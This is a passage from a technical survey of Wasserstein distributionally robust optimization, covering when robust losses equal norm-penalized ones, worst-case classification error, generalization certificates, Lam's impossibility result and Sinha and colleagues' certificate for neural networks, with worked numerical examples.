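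For small radii the remainder hardly matters, because it shrinks with the square of the radius. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2022), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization*, consider a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt N$, a common choice for covering sampling error. The penalty then shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ and the remainder, for Wasserstein distances of order 2 and above, like $1/N$. If the radius has to cover a fixed shift in the population, it does not shrink as $N$ grows, so the remainder does not shrink either.

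Orders between 1 and 2 have larger remainders because the adversary can move points farther, to where the steepness at the starting point poorly predicts the change in loss. Suppose that all the data lie at zero and the loss is $z^{1.5}$ for $z\ge0$. The steepness at zero is zero, so the penalty vanishes, but the robust loss in order 1.5 is $\varepsilon^{1.5}$. At a radius of $\varepsilon=0.01$, the robust loss is 0.001, ten times $\varepsilon^2$.

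The 2022 paper also allows losses with kinks, such as $\min(\theta z,1)$, which rises to 1 and then stays flat. Moving a training point that starts just below the kink raises the loss less than the slope there suggests, because the loss soon flattens. The remainder therefore grows with the number of training points within about a radius of a kink. A fixed model usually has few such points, but training searches over many models with kinks in different places, so the proof needs conditions that control the remainder for all of them at once.

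### Squared loss at a single point

Suppose the sample is a single point $a$, the loss is $z^2$ and the order is 2. The adversary's best choice is to move all the mass away from zero by $\varepsilon$, so the robust loss is exactly $(|a|+\varepsilon)^2$. The steepness at $a$ is $2|a|$, so the penalized value is $a^2+2|a|\varepsilon$.

| Point $a$ | Radius | Exact worst case | Average plus steepness penalty |
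|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gap is always $\varepsilon^2$. Here $h=2$, so it equals the bound $\tfrac12h\varepsilon^2$.

In the second row, the penalized value is 3, but the ball contains the distribution with all its mass at 2, whose loss is 4. The penalized value is therefore not an upper bound on the loss over the ball. If $h$ is known, adding $\tfrac12h\varepsilon^2$ to the value from the steepness penalty gives such a bound. Without a bound on $h$, the penalized value gives no guarantee at a given radius.

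The rows for $a=0$ matter for models with more parameters than training points, which can often fit the sample exactly in many ways. With squared loss, an exact fit has zero loss and zero steepness at every training point, so the steepness penalty cannot distinguish between exact fits. For linear models, the robust loss of an exact fit is $\varepsilon^2\|\beta\|_*^2$, which favours small weights. This does not give robust training an advantage over regularization, though, because the square-root form $\sqrt M+\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ also favours small weights.

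### The worst-case error rate

The error rate assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a correct one. This loss jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. It is flat everywhere else, so its steepness is zero at almost every training point. The Lipschitz bound is therefore infinite and the steepness penalty is zero, so neither is useful.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, worked out the robust problem for this loss using the order-1 Wasserstein distance, with labels held fixed. Let $d_i$ be the distance from training point $i$ to the nearest input that the model would misclassify, or zero if the model already misclassifies the point. The adversary gains nothing by moving a point farther than $d_i$. It causes errors in order of increasing $d_i$, and can move part of a point's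 mass when the remaining budget is too small to move all of it.

Suppose a model classifies ten training points correctly, three of them at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the boundary and the rest at 1 or more. Each point has a mass of 0.1, so moving the nearest three to the boundary uses 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 of the Wasserstein radius. A radius of 0.05 is enough to move the first two, and the remaining 0.02 moves two thirds of the third point's mass. The worst-case error rate is therefore 10% + 10% + 6.7% = 26.7%. Moving a fourth point would use at least 0.1 of the radius, more than the first three together. By contrast, an adversary who could move every point by at most 0.05 would cause no errors.

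A summary such as the smallest margin (the smallest distance $d_i$) cannot replace this calculation. For example, two other models, A and B, also classify ten points correctly. Model A has one point at distance 0.1 and nine at distance 1, while model B has all ten at distance 0.15.

| Radius | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 6.7% |
| 0.05 | 14% | 33.3% |

Model B's smallest margin is larger than model A's, and robust training picks model B at the small radius. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that, in general, robust training at a small enough radius picks the model with the fewest training errors and, if several models tie, the one with the largest margin on the points it classifies correctly. At larger radii, it maximizes the average margin over some share of the data with the smallest margins, which is why it picks model A at a radius of 0.05.

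An ordinary norm penalty on the error rate could not make this choice. Multiplying the weights of a linear classifier by a positive number leaves its decisions unchanged, so the penalty would only shrink the weights towards zero. But a penalty on a different loss does work. The dual formula for the worst-case error rate is

$$\min_{t\ge0}\Big\{t\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max(0,\,1-t\,d_i)\Big\}.$$

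For a linear classifier, $d_i$ is the usual margin $m_i=y_i\beta^\top x_i$ divided by $\|\beta\|_*$, or zero if $m_i$ is negative. One can rescale the weights so that their norm equals $t$, and the expression becomes

$$\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\min\{1,\,\max(0,1-m_i)\}.$$

The summand is the ramp loss, which is the support vector machine's hinge loss capped at 1. Minimizing the ramp loss plus a norm penalty of weight $\varepsilon$ therefore minimizes the worst-case error rate. Statisticians already used the ramp loss because the cap limits the influence of outliers.

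The support vector machine comes close to this as well. Its loss is never below the ramp loss, so its penalized objective is also an upper bound on the worst-case error rate. For a model with no training errors, the two losses are equal, and the bound is exact if the weights are suitably scaled. The losses differ on misclassified points. A point far on the wrong side can dominate the support vector machine's objective, but it counts as only one error in the error rate. The ramp loss is not convex, so training could stop at a poor solution. In Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments, standard descent methods appeared to find the best solution, and on data with mislabelled points the resulting classifier was more robust than one trained with the uncapped loss.

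### When the norm penalty is exact

Chu and colleagues study when a given model's robust loss equals the penalized formula on a given dataset. For the Wasserstein distance of order 1, they require that moving from any training point to any other possible data point changes the loss by at most $L$ times the distance. They also require that, for each training point, there is a possible data point at least $\varepsilon$ away where the loss is higher by almost $L$ times the distance. The robust loss is then exactly the average loss plus $L\varepsilon$.

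For an order $r$ above 1, where the loss is the $r$-th power of a nonnegative function $\psi$, the first condition applies to $\psi$, and the adversary must find a nearly maximal rise at one particular distance from each training point, $\varepsilon\,\psi(z_i)$ divided by the $r$-th root of the average loss. For least squares these are the moves $\varepsilon|r_i|/\sqrt M$ that produced the worst case. (If the average loss is zero, any distance of at least $\varepsilon$ will do.)

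These conditions are sufficient, and they depend on the data and the radius. One example from Chu and colleagues is a loss that is 0 when the score $\beta^\top z$ is below −1, 1 when the score is above 1, and linear in between. Let the weight norm be 1.

- With one training point at a score of 0, the robust loss is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\varepsilon$ up to a radius of 1. It then stays at 1, because the loss cannot go higher.
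- With one training point at a score of −3, the adversary must cross a flat stretch first. Its best purchase is a rise of 1 over a distance of 4, so the robust loss is $\tfrac14\varepsilon$ up to a radius of 4.

The ordinary Lipschitz constant is ½ in both cases, which is twice the correct coefficient in the second. If a sample contains both points with equal weight, no single coefficient is right at every radius. The robust loss exceeds the average by 0.25 at a radius of 0.5 but by only 0.375 at a radius of 1, because the adversary first moves the point whose loss increases more per unit of distance.

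Wu and colleagues ask instead which losses make the formula exact for every data distribution, every radius and every set of allowed weights. They consider convex losses of a linear score, with fixed labels. For orders above 1, the robust problem equals the average loss plus a multiple of $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$ only if the loss is a straight line or an absolute error, up to constants. The loss must have the same steepness everywhere. For the formula with $p$-th powers and roots, they prove that (up to a constant factor) $\psi$ must be one of four functions:

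- the excess above a threshold, $\max(0,x-m)$
- the shortfall below a threshold, $\max(0,m-x)$
- the absolute error beyond a tolerance, $\max(0,|x-m_1|-m_2)$ with $m_2\ge0$
- the absolute error plus a positive constant.

Squared error is on the list because it is the square of an absolute error with no tolerance, but logistic regression in order 2 is not on it. For one training point with a margin of 0, a weight norm of 1 and an order-2 radius of 1, the exact worst-case log-loss is $\log(1+e)\approx1.31$. The steepness penalty gives 1.19, which is too low to be a guarantee, and the norm penalty gives 1.69, which is a valid but loose upper bound.

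The two papers are compatible, because a loss that Wu and colleagues rule out in general can still satisfy the conditions of Chu and colleagues on a particular sample. The impossibility result also covers only two forms of penalty. Wu and colleagues show that when each point may move by at most $\varepsilon$ (the Wasserstein distance of infinite order), the adversary lowers every margin by $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. For the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which the classification method AdaBoost uses, this multiplies the average loss by $e^{\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*}$. Taking logarithms turns this factor into an additive norm penalty. Zhang and colleagues find that, among convex regression objectives that first adjust for the intercept, quantile regression is essentially the only one with an additive penalty for Wasserstein orders above 1.

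### Inputs with limits

If inputs have a limited range, the norm penalty in order 1 can overstate the worst case. In the earlier logistic example, an adversary who could move inputs by at most one unit would raise the average loss by 0.12, while the penalty is 0.30.

Gao and colleagues give an example in which the penalty is wrong even for small radii. The data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the loss is zero up to some point and then curves upwards to reach 1 at the right-hand end. If the rise begins at 0.9, the loss is $\max(0,10z-9)^2$, which has an average of 0.033 and a steepest slope of 20. At a radius of 0.02, the Lipschitz bound is 0.033 + 0.4 = 0.433. The adversary does best by pushing everything above 0.8 to the end, which moves 20% of the mass by an average of 0.1 and gives a worst-case loss of 0.2. The bound is too high because no point can move past 1, and the slope on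 the way there is mostly well below 20.

For bounded inputs and the Wasserstein distance of order 1, Gao and colleagues can therefore prove only that, under mild conditions and up to small terms, the worst-case increase in the loss lies between a fixed fraction of the Lipschitz penalty and the full penalty. Robust training still discourages steep losses, but the penalty no longer equals the worst-case increase.

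Yes/no inputs are a more common limit. Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023) count discrete inputs in 240 of the 496 classification problems in a popular public repository, in *It's All in the Mix*. Suppose a logistic model without an intercept has a weight of 3 on whether a patient smokes, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no, and changing the answer costs 1. For a smoker with the label +1, changing yes to no raises the log-loss from 0.05 to 0.69, a gain of 0.64. For a non-smoker with the label −1, changing no to yes raises it from 0.69 to 3.05, a gain of 2.36. The norm penalty assumes a gain of 3 per unit of cost, more than any patient's change produces, because it lets the adversary move the input to impossible values such as 50.

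Belbasi and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, problems with discrete inputs do not reduce to regularized ones, whatever the loss. The robust loss stays the same if a yes/no input may take any value between 0 and 1, but it changes if the input may take any value at all. The exact problem is harder to solve, since 20 yes/no inputs have over a million combinations and the adversary could move each training point to any of them. Their algorithm adds only the combinations that matter as it runs. On standard benchmark datasets, it could outperform methods that ignore the limits on the inputs. But they present the method as a remedy for overfitting, so these results are not evidence about distribution shift.

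### Labels with a finite price

In classification, the equivalence also fails when the distance between labels is finite, as Gao and colleagues noted in 2017. For logistic regression, a finite distance adds the penalty on overconfidence described earlier, which can change the choice of model. Take a logistic model C with a weight norm of 1 and an average log-loss of 0.30. One training point in ten has a margin of 5, and the rest have margins below 1. Suppose changing a label counts as a distance of 1 and the radius is 0.05. Moving inputs alone would raise the average loss by at most 0.05. But the adversary can change the labels of 5% of the data, all at points with a margin of 5, which raises the loss on each by 5 and the average by 0.25. The worst case is therefore 0.55, compared with 0.35 from the norm penalty alone.

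In regression, letting labels move at a finite transport cost can still give an exact penalty. For absolute error and the order-1 Wasserstein distance, if the transport cost is the distance an input moves plus the distance its label moves, the 2017 paper derives the exact penalty $\varepsilon\max(\|\beta\|_*,1)$. This penalty is unusual because it does not shrink the weights while their norm is below 1. Up to that point, the adversary does at least as well by moving the labels directly, and smaller weights don't protect against that.

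### A guarantee or a penalty?

Gao and colleagues define the Wasserstein regularizer as the robust loss minus the average loss. By that definition, every robust problem is a penalized one, as long as the penalty may depend on the data, so calling this difference a penalty does not settle whether it is useful. The important question is whether someone can get the same protection without solving the robust problem.

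Models trained with ordinary regularization can get the same kind of guarantee. A loss that is curved or has jumps changes the worst-case value but not the distributions in the Wasserstein ball, and limits on the inputs only remove distributions from the ball. The exact worst-case value also applies to any fixed model. For example, someone using an ordinary support vector machine can sort the training points by distance to the decision boundary and compute the worst-case error rate in a spreadsheet. The dual formula may be hard to evaluate for more complicated losses, but that difficulty does not depend on how the model was trained.

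Penalized and robust training may not select the same model. Model D, like model C, has a weight norm of 1, but it has an average log-loss of 0.35 and no margin above 1. A norm penalty of weight 0.05 gives C a score of 0.35 and D a score of 0.40, so penalized training selects C. If flipping a label counts as a distance of 1, the worst-case losses are 0.55 for C and 0.40 for D, so robust training selects D. Both models have valid certificates over the same ball, but D's guarantees a much lower loss.

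This is a real advantage of the robust formulation, although a data-dependent penalty that includes the label changes would also select D. The advantage also depends on the distance the analyst assigns to a label change. If wrong labels like these do not occur in deployment, and the data otherwise resemble the training sample, choosing D raises average loss by about 0.05.

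## Predicting test loss when the data source stays the same

When the data source stays the same, the radius has to cover only sampling error, so it can shrink as the sample grows. Much of the theory since 2015 concerns how fast it can shrink. If the radius is too small, the bound may be false, and if it is too large, the bound is too high to be useful.

### Covering the source

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's certificate bounds the true loss whenever the ball contains the source distribution $P$. The bound holds for every model at once, including the one that training selects. The remaining step is to find a radius at which the ball contains $P$ with, say, 95% probability.

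For this they rely on a theorem by Fournier and Guillin about how close a sample comes to its source. Let $d$ be the number of coordinates of a data point, label included. For $d\ge3$ and a source whose extreme values are exponentially rare, the version that Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues use is

$$\Pr\big[W_1(P,\hat P_N)\ge\varepsilon\big]\le c_1e^{-c_2N\varepsilon^d}\qquad(\varepsilon\le1),$$

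where $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the source's tails and on $d$. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a radius proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. Ignoring the constants, this rate compares with $N^{-1/2}$ as follows.

| Sample size | $N^{-1/d}$, 10 dimensions | $N^{-1/d}$, 100 dimensions | $N^{-1/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.001 |
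| 1,000,000,000 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.00003 |

In $d$ dimensions, halving the radius takes $2^d$ times as much data, which is about a thousand times as much when $d = 10$ and $10^{30}$ times as much when $d = 100$.

The logistic model from earlier has a training loss of 0.30 and a weight norm of 3. With a million examples in 10 dimensions, the radius is about 0.25, so the model's certificate is 0.30 + 3·0.25 = 1.05, well above the 0.693 loss from guessing. A radius of 0.001 would give a certificate of 0.303.

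A better proof would not help much. In many dimensions, even a million points lie far apart, so most of the source's mass is some distance from the nearest training point, and every transport plan has to move it at least that far. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023) point out in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* that for any source with a probability density, the expected distance between sample and source shrinks no faster than $N^{-1/d}$. Sources with finitely many possible outcomes are an exception.

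One advantage of covering is that it places no restriction on the models, so the bound holds even for classes flexible enough to fit any labels, where the usual theory of generalization gives no guarantee.

### Why a smaller ball can be enough

Bounding a model's test loss doesn't require a Wasserstein ball large enough to contain the source. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is the largest difference between two distributions' averages of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. A ball that contains the source therefore limits how much the average of every such function can differ between the training sample and the source, but a loss bound only has to cover the model's own loss function.

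For a model chosen before seeing the data, the average loss on $N$ examples typically differs from the expected loss by the standard deviation of the loss divided by $\sqrt N$. If the logistic model's loss has a standard deviation of 0.6, then with 10,000 examples the expected loss exceeds the sample average by more than 0.01 only about 5% of the time. The robust loss adds $3\varepsilon$ to the average, so a radius of $\varepsilon = 0.0033$ is enough to account for a gap of 0.01. A ball large enough to contain the source distribution in 10 dimensions would need a radius of about 0.40.

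Training complicates this because it uses the data to choose the model, so the radius must work for every model it might have chosen. Liu and colleagues note that arguments for small balls typically reintroduce conditions on the complexity of the loss functions, like those in the theory of ERM. The faster rate therefore requires giving up the generality that made covering attractive.

Blanchet, Kang and Murthy obtained the rate $N^{-1/2}$ with the rule described earlier, which only requires the ball to contain some distribution for which the true weights are the best choice. Suppose the task is to estimate a mean under squared loss, the true mean is 5, and the sample average is 5.2. The best estimate under any distribution is that distribution's mean, so the ball needs to contain a distribution with a mean of 5. Shifting every point down by 0.2 produces one with the least transport. The required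 radius is therefore the error of the sample average, which is below $1.96\,\sigma/\sqrt N$ in about 95% of large samples, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data. For other losses, they calculate the least transport that makes the average gradient at the true weights zero. Before the transport, that average gradient is of order $N^{-1/2}$.

Gao credits this as the first rule to choose the radius without the dependence on dimension, but notes that it holds only in the limit of large samples with the number of dimensions fixed. The rule also gives a confidence region for the best weights rather than a bound on test loss. A ball that contains a distribution with the right mean may still understate the loss. In the example, the shifted sample has the same variance as the original sample, which can be well below the source's.

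### Finite samples and a remainder

For linear models whose loss has a finite Lipschitz constant, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proved a finite-sample bound that holds for all permitted weights at once. Quadrupling the sample size halves the radius the bound uses in any dimension, but the radius grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. The bound requires an upper limit on the size of the weights and a positive lower limit on the relevant norm. In regression with movable labels, the lower limit holds automatically because the relevant norm is that of $(\beta,-1)$. In classification, the lower limit excludes models with very small weights.

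Gao covers more general losses. The main condition is that the source satisfies a transportation-information inequality, meaning that its Wasserstein distance from any other distribution is at most a constant times the square root of their relative entropy (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). For the order-1 distance, this amounts to having tails about as thin as a normal distribution's, and the order-2 condition is stricter. Then, with high probability, every model in the class has an expected loss of at most its robust loss at a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$ plus a remainder of order $1/N$, up to logarithmic factors.

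The constants depend on the model class. For smooth families with $k$ parameters, Gao's general argument gives a radius of order $\sqrt{k/N}$. For linear models with the order-1 Wasserstein distance, the formula doesn't include the number of input variables, but it does include the typical length of the input vector. If an analyst standardizes every variable, that length grows like the square root of the number of variables, so the formula still depends mildly on dimension.

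### Exact bounds, and what they cover beyond the source

A bound is called exact when the robust loss alone is at least the expected loss, with no remainder. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, proved such a bound with radii of order $N^{-1/2}$ for many nonlinear models. They use the Wasserstein distance of order 2 (with half the squared distance as the cost, which only changes the units). With high probability, for every model in the class,

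$$\text{robust loss at radius }\varepsilon\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\quad\text{for all }Q\text{ with }W_2(P,Q)^2\le\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_N),$$

where $\varepsilon_N$ is of order $N^{-1/2}$. The source itself is one such $Q$, and so is any shifted distribution close enough to the source.

The theorem allows much larger shifts than covering does. Suppose a sample lies 0.87 from its source, as in the table for a million points in 100 dimensions. By the triangle inequality, a ball of radius 1 around the sample covers shifts of up to 0.13. If $\varepsilon_N$ is 0.001, the theorem covers shifts of up to $\sqrt{1\cdot0.999}$, or almost 1. For each model, the ball only has to contain some distribution that is at least as bad for that model as the shifted ones, rather than all the shifted distributions themselves.

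Azizian and colleagues also prove the reverse inequality, so the robust loss at radius $\varepsilon$ lies between two robust losses around the source, with squared radii $\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_N)$ and $\varepsilon(\varepsilon+\varepsilon_N)$. As the sample grows with the radius fixed, the certificate therefore approaches the worst-case loss over distributions within that radius of the source itself. The user still has to judge whether the target lies within that radius.

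The theorem needs data in a bounded convex set and losses that are twice differentiable with well-behaved derivatives. No model's loss may be flat across the whole source, and a further condition restricts how losses behave near their highest values. The radius must stay below about half of a critical radius, the distance at which, for some model in the class, the adversary could move all of the source's mass to the points with the highest loss. Beyond that distance, the robust loss equals the maximum loss and no longer depends on the data. The condition on highest values can be dropped if the radius also stays below another constant, which the paper does not calculate. Neural networks with smooth activation functions then qualify, but those with the common ReLU activation do not, because ReLU has a kink at zero.

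*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) removes the smoothness conditions. The data may be continuous, discrete or mixed, and the transport cost may be any continuous function that is zero only when a point does not move. The losses need only be continuous, so ReLU networks are included. The data space must still be bounded, and the class of losses must not be too rich, a condition that networks with bounded weights meet.

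Their main theorem covers only the source, but a step in its proof also covers shifts. For radii between $\alpha/\sqrt N$ and roughly a quarter of the critical radius, the robust loss on the sample is at least the robust loss around the source with the radius reduced by $\alpha/\sqrt N$. The radius here is a transport cost, so if the cost is squared distance, a radius of order $N^{-1/2}$ corresponds to a distance of order $N^{-1/4}$. Azizian and colleagues get a distance of order $N^{-1/2}$ under stricter assumptions. For a million examples, $N^{-1/4}$ is about 0.03 and $N^{-1/2}$ is 0.001.

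The theorem's weak point is the constant $\alpha$, which depends on the largest loss, the complexity of the class, and a lower bound for $\gamma$, the multiplier on the transport term in the dual formula. Suppose the largest loss, that lower bound and the critical radius are all 1, and the complexity term is zero, which is more favourable than any real class of models. At 95% confidence, $\alpha$ is then about 197, and the theorem starts to apply at about 700,000 examples. For logistic regression $\alpha$ can be far larger, because the lower bound that Le and Malick derive for $\gamma$ shrinks exponentially as inputs and weights grow. With inputs in a ball of diameter 2 and squared weight norms between 1 and 4, the bound is 0.00004, which puts $\alpha$ above 50 billion. Le and Malick acknowledge that the constants could be improved. For now, the theorem establishes a rate but does not give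 a usable radius.

### The same bounds for penalized models

Le and Malick's inequality holds for all models in the class simultaneously, so the robust loss of a model trained by ERM or with a penalty is also an exact bound on its test loss. They call exact bounds "out of reach of ERM-based models", which is true if the training loss is used as the bound, but not if the robust loss is.

Even the difference between exact and ordinary bounds is partly one of bookkeeping. The ordinary kind uses the Rademacher complexity of a class, which measures how well its models can match random signs attached to the training points. For linear models with a weight norm of at most $B$ and a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, the standard result is that, with high probability,

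$$\mathbb{E}_P[\ell]\le\text{training loss}+2B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2/N}+\text{a confidence term}$$

for all of them. For logistic regression in order 1, the robust loss is the training loss plus $\varepsilon\|\beta\|_*$. With $\varepsilon$ of order $N^{-1/2}$ this is a bound of much the same form, and the allowance for sampling error has merely moved inside the robust loss.

The robust version has no numerical advantage either. With a million examples, 100 standardized inputs and $B=3$, the complexity term is 2·3·10/1000 = 0.06. For the same problem, Gao's formula gives a radius of at least 0.108 at 95% confidence, which means an allowance of 0.32 for a weight norm of 3. Gao describes the result as consistent with existing bounds for linear prediction, but claims that it has the advantage of not requiring bounded inputs or a bounded loss, and that its allowance depends on the model's own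 norm instead of the largest norm permitted. Gao also states the theorem directly for training with a Lipschitz penalty, so people who use penalties can cite it without mentioning a Wasserstein ball.

Even when the data source shifts, the older tools are enough for Lipschitz losses. If the target distribution is within order-1 Wasserstein distance $s$ of the source, adding $s$ times the model's Lipschitz constant to the standard bound gives a guarantee whose sampling error also shrinks at the rate $N^{-1/2}$. The exact theorems add the most when this bound is infinite or loose, as with squared error on a large bounded range, or with networks whose loss is steep in only a few places.

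### Lam's impossibility result

A bound on a robust model's loss doesn't show that the model is better than one trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM). *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) compares the trained models directly, by how much their expected loss on the data source exceeds that of the best possible parameters $\theta^*$. It shows that, in large samples, neither penalties nor distributional robustness can improve on ERM.

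The argument assumes that the solution responds smoothly to the data and to the radius:

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N I(z_i)+\varepsilon K+\text{smaller terms}.$$

The function $I$ gives the influence of each data point and averages zero under the source, and $K$ is the direction and speed in which the solution moves as the radius grows. Let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the expected loss at $\theta^*$. Close to the minimum, the shortfall is about $\tfrac12(\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*)^\top H(\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\theta^*)$. Now set $\varepsilon=\tau/\sqrt N$ and write $U$ for $\sqrt N$ times the average influence, which is approximately normal with mean zero. Then

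$$N\cdot\text{shortfall}\approx\tfrac12U^\top HU+\tau K^\top HU+\tfrac12\tau^2K^\top HK.$$

The first term is the shortfall of ERM, and the last is a positive constant, the bias from the radius. The middle term adds only variability, since it averages zero even for a given value of the first term, because $U$ and $-U$ are equally likely and give the same first term. A positive radius therefore makes the shortfall larger on average and more variable, so ERM does at least as well under every criterion that penalizes large shortfalls at least proportionally. If the radius shrinks faster than $N^{-1/2}$, the last two terms vanish and the methods perform equally well.

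Lam's result requires a smooth problem, a fixed number of parameters, a sample that is large relative to that number, a radius that goes to zero, and a nonzero $K^\top HK$. Outside these conditions a penalty can help, and an example shows how this is consistent with Lam's result. Suppose we estimate a mean of 1 from data with a standard deviation of 1 by minimizing the average of $(z_i-m)^2$ plus a penalty $c\,m^2$. The solution is the sample average divided by $1+c$. The table gives its expected shortfall as a multiple of the shortfall without a penalty.

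| Sample size | $c=1/N$ | $c=1/\sqrt N$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 1.96 |

The light penalty always helps, by 9% with ten examples and by almost nothing with ten thousand. The heavier penalty, which shrinks at the rate that loss bounds require for the radius, eventually doubles the shortfall.

Robust training has had its successes on small samples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues trained support vector machines on 500 images to tell similar handwritten digits apart, and tested them on about 12,000 others. One version had the usual norm penalty. The other was robust, with a finite weight on label changes that they tuned by cross-validation together with the radius. With polynomial decision boundaries, the robust version raised accuracy from 95.2% to 97.0% on threes against eights and from 95.0% to 96.5% on fours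 against nines. With a Gaussian kernel, which allows more flexible boundaries, the gains were only 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the gains did not come from robustness to shift. The robust version also had an extra setting to tune, and one option for that setting was equivalent to the ordinary norm penalty.

Quantile regression shows the same dependence on sample size. In simulations with 30 inputs, Zhang and colleagues predicted the 90% quantile with robust and penalized regression at matching penalty weights. Robust regression had the lower test loss with 50 and 100 examples, and the gap narrowed at 200. The difference came from the intercept. In a related run with 50 examples and a radius of $N^{-1/2}$, the true intercept was 6.4, the penalized estimate averaged 4.4 and the robust one averaged 7.2. The robust estimate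 was too high, which adds less to the loss at the 90% quantile than being too low.

### The tuned radius and the certifying radius

Cross-validation looks for the radius that gives the best model. A certificate needs a radius at which the robust loss is high enough to bound the true loss. These are different goals, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues compared the results in a simulation of quantile regression in order 2. They drew samples of between 10 and 10,000 examples, 100 times for each size, and searched radii from 0.001 to 2. For each sample size they recorded three radii:

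- the average radius that five-fold cross-validation selected
- the average radius that gave the lowest loss on 10,000 test points
- the smallest radius at which the robust loss was at least the test loss in 95% of the trials.

All three radii fell roughly in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, which supports the theory's rate for the certifying radius. The radii could still differ by a constant factor at every sample size, so the shared rate does not show that a cross-validated radius provides a certificate.

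The best radius also fell like $N^{-1/2}$, which seems to conflict with Lam's result that such a radius should hurt in large samples. This may be because the experiment uses the test data to choose the best radius separately for each sample. In the example of estimating a mean of 1, if the sample average is 1.1, a penalty weight of 0.1 corrects it perfectly, and if it is 0.9, the best weight is zero. The average of these best weights is of order $N^{-1/2}$ because the errors they correct are of that order. But the sample alone doesn't reveal which case has occurred, and a fixed weight of that size does harm.

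Zhang and colleagues prove their guarantee only for a radius much larger than any they tried in their experiment. Their theorem requires only slightly more than a finite variance and holds for every Wasserstein order, but the radius must be at least $360\sqrt{d+2}/\sqrt N$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $N$ is the number of examples. With 30 inputs and 10,000 examples, that is more than 20, while the largest radius they tried was 2. Lowering the required radius to 2 would take over a million examples. In the experiment, they found radii that worked by drawing 100 fresh samples from a known source, which nobody with a single dataset can do.

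A practitioner can train with the radius or penalty chosen by cross-validation and compute the certificate at a larger radius. This avoids the harm that Lam describes, but the practitioner must still find the larger radius.

If the data source stays the same, held-out data give a simpler way to bound the expected loss. Suppose an analyst holds out 1,000 examples, trains on the rest, and finds that the trained model's loss has a standard deviation of 0.6 on the held-out examples. An approximate 95% upper bound on the expected loss is then the held-out average plus 1.645·0.6/√1000, or about 0.03. This bound doesn't require a Wasserstein ball, a Lipschitz constant or a limit on the model's complexity, and it works equally well for robust, penalized and unpenalized training. However, it leaves 1,000 fewer examples for training, which matters most in the small samples where robust training has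 shown its gains.

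## A neural network with a computed certificate

Held-out data bound a model's loss only under the source distribution. In 2017, Sinha and colleagues proposed a bound, designed for neural networks, that also covers nearby distributions. A neural network passes its input through layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function, the activation, to every entry of the result. The network's loss is not convex in the input, so the exact penalty formulas for linear models don't apply.

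### A fixed price in place of a fixed radius

The dual formula requires, for each training point, the highest value of the loss minus the transport penalty. With a network, the search for this value can stop at a local peak far below the highest one. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by giving up control of the radius. They fix the price $\gamma$ per unit of transport and train the network to minimize the average of the surrogate loss

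$$\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_i)\big\},$$

where $c$ is the squared Euclidean distance between the inputs, or infinity if the labels differ. The adversary may now move the data as far as it likes but pays for every move, so a high price keeps the moves short.

A large $\gamma$ also makes the search easy. Let $h$ again be the smoothness constant, the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit of distance. Along any straight line, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at most $h$, while $\gamma$ times the squared distance curves upwards at a rate of $2\gamma$. Once $\gamma$ exceeds $h/2$, the loss minus this penalty curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak, and gradient ascent (repeated small steps in the direction of steepest rise) will find it. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\gamma>h$, which also covers transport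 costs that curve half as fast.

At each training step, the algorithm draws an example, takes 15 uphill steps from it to find the altered input, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at that input. For smooth losses, it converges at the same rate as ordinary gradient training to a point where the training objective is flat, though that point may not be the best one. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ERM.

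### The certificate, term by term

The main theorem says that, with high probability and for all weights $\theta$, budgets $\rho$ and prices $\gamma$ at once,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;z)]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+s_N.$$

The left side is the worst expected loss over all distributions within a squared-distance budget $\rho$ of the source $P_0$. The right side is the sum of the penalty multiplier times the budget, the average surrogate loss on the training sample, and an allowance $s_N$ for sampling error.

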